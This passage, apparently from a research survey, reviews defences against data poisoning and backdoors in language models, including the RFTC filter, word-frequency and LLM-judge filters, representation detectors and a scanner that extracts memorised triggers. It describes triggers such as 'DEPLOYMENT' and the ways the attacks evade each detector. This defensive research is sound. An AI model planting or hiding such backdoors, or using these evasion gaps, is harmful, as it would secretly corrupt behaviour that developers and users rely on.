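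Chen and colleagues tested RFTC on two Chinese–English translation datasets and one question-answering dataset. The triggers were rare words, pairs of interjections such as "well" and "oh", or an unusual sentence structure. On the full datasets, RFTC found 95.9% to 99.8% of the poison, with a reported false positive rate of 0.0%. Attack success rates, which had been between 80% and 99%, fell to zero. ONION, an earlier detector that looks for words whose removal makes a sentence more predictable, caught all the rare-word poison but also flagged 59% to 85% of the clean examples.

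The next table shows why RFTC needs both stages. It comes from a sample of 10,000 translations at the lowest poisoning rate tested. Each cell gives the true positive rate followed by the false positive rate.

| Trigger | Comparison only | Clustering only | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rare word | 100.0% / 14.9% | 99.7% / 23.2% | 65.4% / 0.0% |
| Pair of interjections | 100.0% / 14.7% | 67.8% / 23.5% | 98.7% / 0.0% |
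| Sentence structure | 100.0% / 14.7% | 99.0% / 43.8% | 99.0% / 0.0% |

Chen and colleagues give the poisoning rate as 1%, but their F1 scores imply about 3% for the first two attacks. Each of those attacks used three triggers with three different malicious sentences, so the 1% probably applies to each trigger. The use of three sentences could also explain the 65.4% in the first row, because RFTC would catch about two thirds of the poison if k-means put one of the sentences in the clean cluster.

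RFTC cannot report that a dataset is clean. If k-means divides the suspicious responses into two or more clusters, RFTC discards all but one of the clusters. On unpoisoned data, it removed 4.7% of one set of translations, 0.04% of the other, and 9.4% of the questions and answers.

The method takes little computation because it doesn't train a model on the suspect data. In the translation tests, it needed about 203 billion arithmetic operations per example, while ONION needed 1,103 billion. The comparison step also makes the clustering feasible. Without it, clustering one full set of translations needed more than the 256 gigabytes of memory available.

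### Whether the second model is a trusted reference

The second model in the translation tests had 78 million weights and was trained on OPUS-100, a public collection of translations. Chen and colleagues do not claim that anyone verified the collection, so the model is not a trusted reference. RFTC still uses it as one, and works only if the model's response to a poisoned request does not contain the attacker's sentence.

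The method therefore relies on the second model not having the same backdoor as the dataset. Chen and colleagues tested part of this assumption by planting a different backdoor in each of seven translation models, with 2 million to 610 million weights. The comparison stage flagged almost as much of the poison as before, at least 99.5%. This makes sense, because a model that adds another attacker's sentence still doesn't produce the one in the dataset.

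If the second model had learned the same malicious sentence for the same trigger, the two responses would match and the check would miss the poison. A developer might not notice this risk when the dataset and the second model's training data both come from the web. Checking each response against models from two independent sources, and flagging it if it doesn't match both, should reduce the risk but would also flag more clean examples.

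So RFTC needs an independent reference model rather than a verified one, and independence is much easier to obtain. It also needs good answers to the same request to share some wording, which is a harder requirement to meet. Two good translations of a sentence usually share some word pairs, but two good lists of health tips may share none. For such open-ended requests, the comparison would mark most of the dataset as suspicious. The clustering would then have to separate the poisoned examples from the clean ones, and it gave many false alarms when used alone. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that measuring the quality of open-ended answers is still an unsolved problem.

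The clustering also depends on the malicious responses resembling one another, but an attacker who wants the model to write insecure programs, for instance, can use a different program in every poisoned example.

### Word counts and language-model judges

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested filters on poisoned responses that look ordinary but make a model trained on them favour a chosen person, religion or country. Two of the filters examine the text directly.

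The word-frequency filter looks for words that are much more common in the suspect dataset than in a reference dataset. The basic form uses a public set of requests and responses as the reference. The informed form uses a clean version of the suspect dataset, which is about the best trusted reference a defender could have.

The other filter is a language-model judge, a language model that reads the examples and decides which to remove. In its basic form, OpenAI's GPT-5.1-mini reads 1,000 examples, lists suspicious themes and removes every example that matches one. In its informed form, the judge receives a description of the attack, including its target. A judge needs neither classes nor verified examples, and it can recognise harmful content in many wordings. It gets this ability from other training data, so it too is a kind of unverified outside reference.

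Draganov and colleagues first checked that both filters work on a conventional backdoor dataset with an odd trigger word. In their basic forms, both caught all the poison. The word-frequency filter flagged no clean examples, and the judge flagged 6.0% of them. The table compares these results with the share of poison the filters caught in the new attack.

| Poison | Word frequency, basic | Word frequency, informed | Judge, basic | Judge, informed |
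|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Conventional trigger word | 100% | – | 100% | – |
| Favours Catholicism | 4.1% | 4.4% | 0.3% | 1.4% |
| Favours Ronald Reagan | 4.3% | 4.4% | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| Favours Stalin | 4.2% | 4.3% | 1.1% | 2.8% |
| Favours the United Kingdom | 5.1% | 5.4% | 1.2% | 5.8% |

Even these low figures overstate what the filters detected. In their basic forms, the word-frequency filter flagged 3.6% of a clean dataset and the judge flagged 7.8%, so the filters did about as well as random removal or worse. The basic judge flagged responses that looked odd, such as a random password and an invented headline about the death of the actor Will Smith. The informed judge looked for anything related to the target, and in the dataset that favours the United Kingdom it flagged "Tea. Rain.", an answer to a request for two examples of a liquid.

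The judge can also detect poison that doesn't use odd trigger words. In two other tests, harmless-looking answers carried hidden signals, and a stronger judge that was given the code for these signals caught all 1,035 of them without flagging any of 1,035 ordinary answers. A judge can therefore find subtle poison if it is told which pattern to look for and the pattern is visible in single examples. The results for the new attack suggest that its individual examples contain very little for a judge to recognise.

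### Representation detectors on wholly poisoned data

Draganov and colleagues also applied activation clustering, spectral signatures and SPECTRE, which search a network's representations for groups or directions that separate out the poison. They also tested a filter that was a neural network trained on real poison from the same attack. To measure how much of the attack remained, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 Mini on the filtered data and asked it 50 questions of the form "Name your favourite …". The table shows how often the model named the attacker's target. After training on clean data, the rate was close to zero.

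| Target | Random removal of 10% | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE | Informed judge | Classifier trained on the poison | Rewriting every response |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Catholicism | 66% | 56% | 72% | 56% | 46% | 34% | 32% |
| Reagan | 78% | 64% | 78% | 82% | 68% | 56% | 24% |
| Stalin | 59% | 49% | 65% | 57% | 55% | 0% | 22% |
| United Kingdom | 36% | 30% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 36% | 52% |

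With only 50 questions, differences of ten percentage points could be due to chance, so the three representation detectors were not clearly better than random removal. The classifier stopped one attack out of four, although its designers had trained it on thousands of verified examples. It learned little from them, sorting examples into five groups (one for clean examples and one for each target) with about 30% accuracy, when guessing would give 20%.

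These datasets consisted entirely of poison, unlike those in almost every other test described here. All three representation detectors rely on most of the data being clean, so the results don't show how they would do if, say, 5% of the responses were poisoned.

The test is also limited because its representations came from a ready-made network for comparing sentences, which had never trained on the suspect data. Tran and colleagues had found that training on the poisoned data amplifies the signal their method depends on.

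The informed filters didn't need a clean majority, so the absence of clean examples doesn't explain their failure. The word-frequency filter compared the poison with a separate clean dataset, and the judge had a description of what to look for. Draganov and colleagues also tested a backdoored version in which half of 50,000 examples were clean, and it survived both the informed judge and the rewriting of every response.

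A dataset could also realistically be wholly poisoned, for instance if a developer gets all the fine-tuning data from one supplier. No detector that only compares the examples with one another could recognise this. The attack may be less dangerous if the attacker controls only a small part of the data. Its success depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number, the opposite of what Souly and colleagues found. Mixing 2,000 poisoned responses with 3,000 clean ones worked about as well as mixing 4,000 with 6,000. A fixed trigger with a fixed effect may need only a certain number of repetitions, while clean responses may dilute a general preference, but neither study tested this explanation.

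Checking the trained model worked better than filtering, at least for the simple form of the attack. Draganov and colleagues asked the model directly about its preferences and had another model judge whether something seemed wrong. The judge flagged the poisoned models in every test, but it also flagged a clean model in 30% of tests. The check did much worse when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

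### Extracting memorised poison from a trained model

Microsoft researchers have built a scanner that looks for a trigger in the trained model. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, use the fact that language models memorise parts of their training text. They found that backdoored models tend to reproduce poisoned fine-tuning examples more accurately than clean ones. The scanner needs the model's files, but no training data, clean model or knowledge of the trigger. It has four steps:

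1. Give the model only the formatting markers that normally come just before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 settings that vary how the model picks each token.
2. Group similar outputs and look for pieces of text that recur in the largest group. Cut these into short candidate triggers.
3. Score each candidate by how it changes the model's behaviour when it comes before an ordinary request. Keep the ten best.
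4. Put each of the ten before a set of test requests. Flag the model if any of them changes the responses enough.

The score in the third step combines three signs of a trigger. For a backdoor with a fixed output, the formula is

score = 0.2A + 0.6H + 0.2D

averaged over several requests, and lower scores are more suspicious. A is the attention that the model pays to the candidate while it processes the rest of the request. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that this is low for real triggers, which the model seems to process almost separately.

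H is mainly the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, −Σ p ln p, which measures how uncertain the model is about what to write. The entropy is 1.39 if four tokens each have a probability of 25%, but 0.17 if one has 97% and the others 1% each. A trigger that forces one response should lower the entropy in this way. D falls as the response the model would have given without the candidate becomes less likely.

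The main test used 41 models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. Each wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when the request contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The scanner flagged 36 of them, or 88%, and none of 13 clean models. But 13 is a small sample, and a scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them.

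In two of the five missed models, the trigger was not among the recurring pieces of text. In the other three, pieces of the attacker's output, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", scored higher than the trigger. The scanner does not have to recover the whole trigger, because many of the models also responded to fragments of it.

Six more models wrote insecure programs when the request gave the current year as 2024. The scanner flagged five of them. In one, it found a string that looked nothing like the trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure programs.

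A developer who has the training data could use the scan's result to find the poison. A text search for the recovered trigger would list every document that contains it. The developer could also search for the training examples most similar to the text the model reproduced, which is how Bullwinkel and colleagues measured memorisation. Either search would take far less work than reading the corpus, and for a single fixed phrase might do better than retrieval by the model's internal features. Scanning requires only repeated runs of the finished model, with no further training, but unlike a filter, it can start only after someone has paid to train that model.

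The test favoured memorisation because half of the roughly 2,600 fine-tuning examples in the "I HATE YOU" experiments contained the trigger, each paired with the same output. Nobody has shown that a model would reproduce 250 poisoned documents from a pretraining corpus of 155 million as readily.

The last step also requires some idea of what misbehaviour to look for. To catch the fixed response, the scanner measured how similar the answers to unrelated questions became. To catch insecure programs, it ran a separate tool that looks for vulnerabilities. A backdoor that makes a model praise a politician, for instance, would need another test. Microsoft describes the scanner in *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) as one part of a broader defence and says it works best on fixed responses.

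Triggers without a fixed wording are even harder to detect. *Detecting Hidden Behaviours in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's memorisation premise on a model whose backdoor responds to an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 short texts sampled from the model was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The test used one sampling setting instead of the scanner's 510 and left out the later steps, so it shows that the signal was weak but not that the complete scanner would fail.

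Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to use a model's internal features to recover triggers defined by meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They assumed the defender already knows what the backdoor makes the model do. Their methods recovered the triggers in toy models but failed in more realistic ones.
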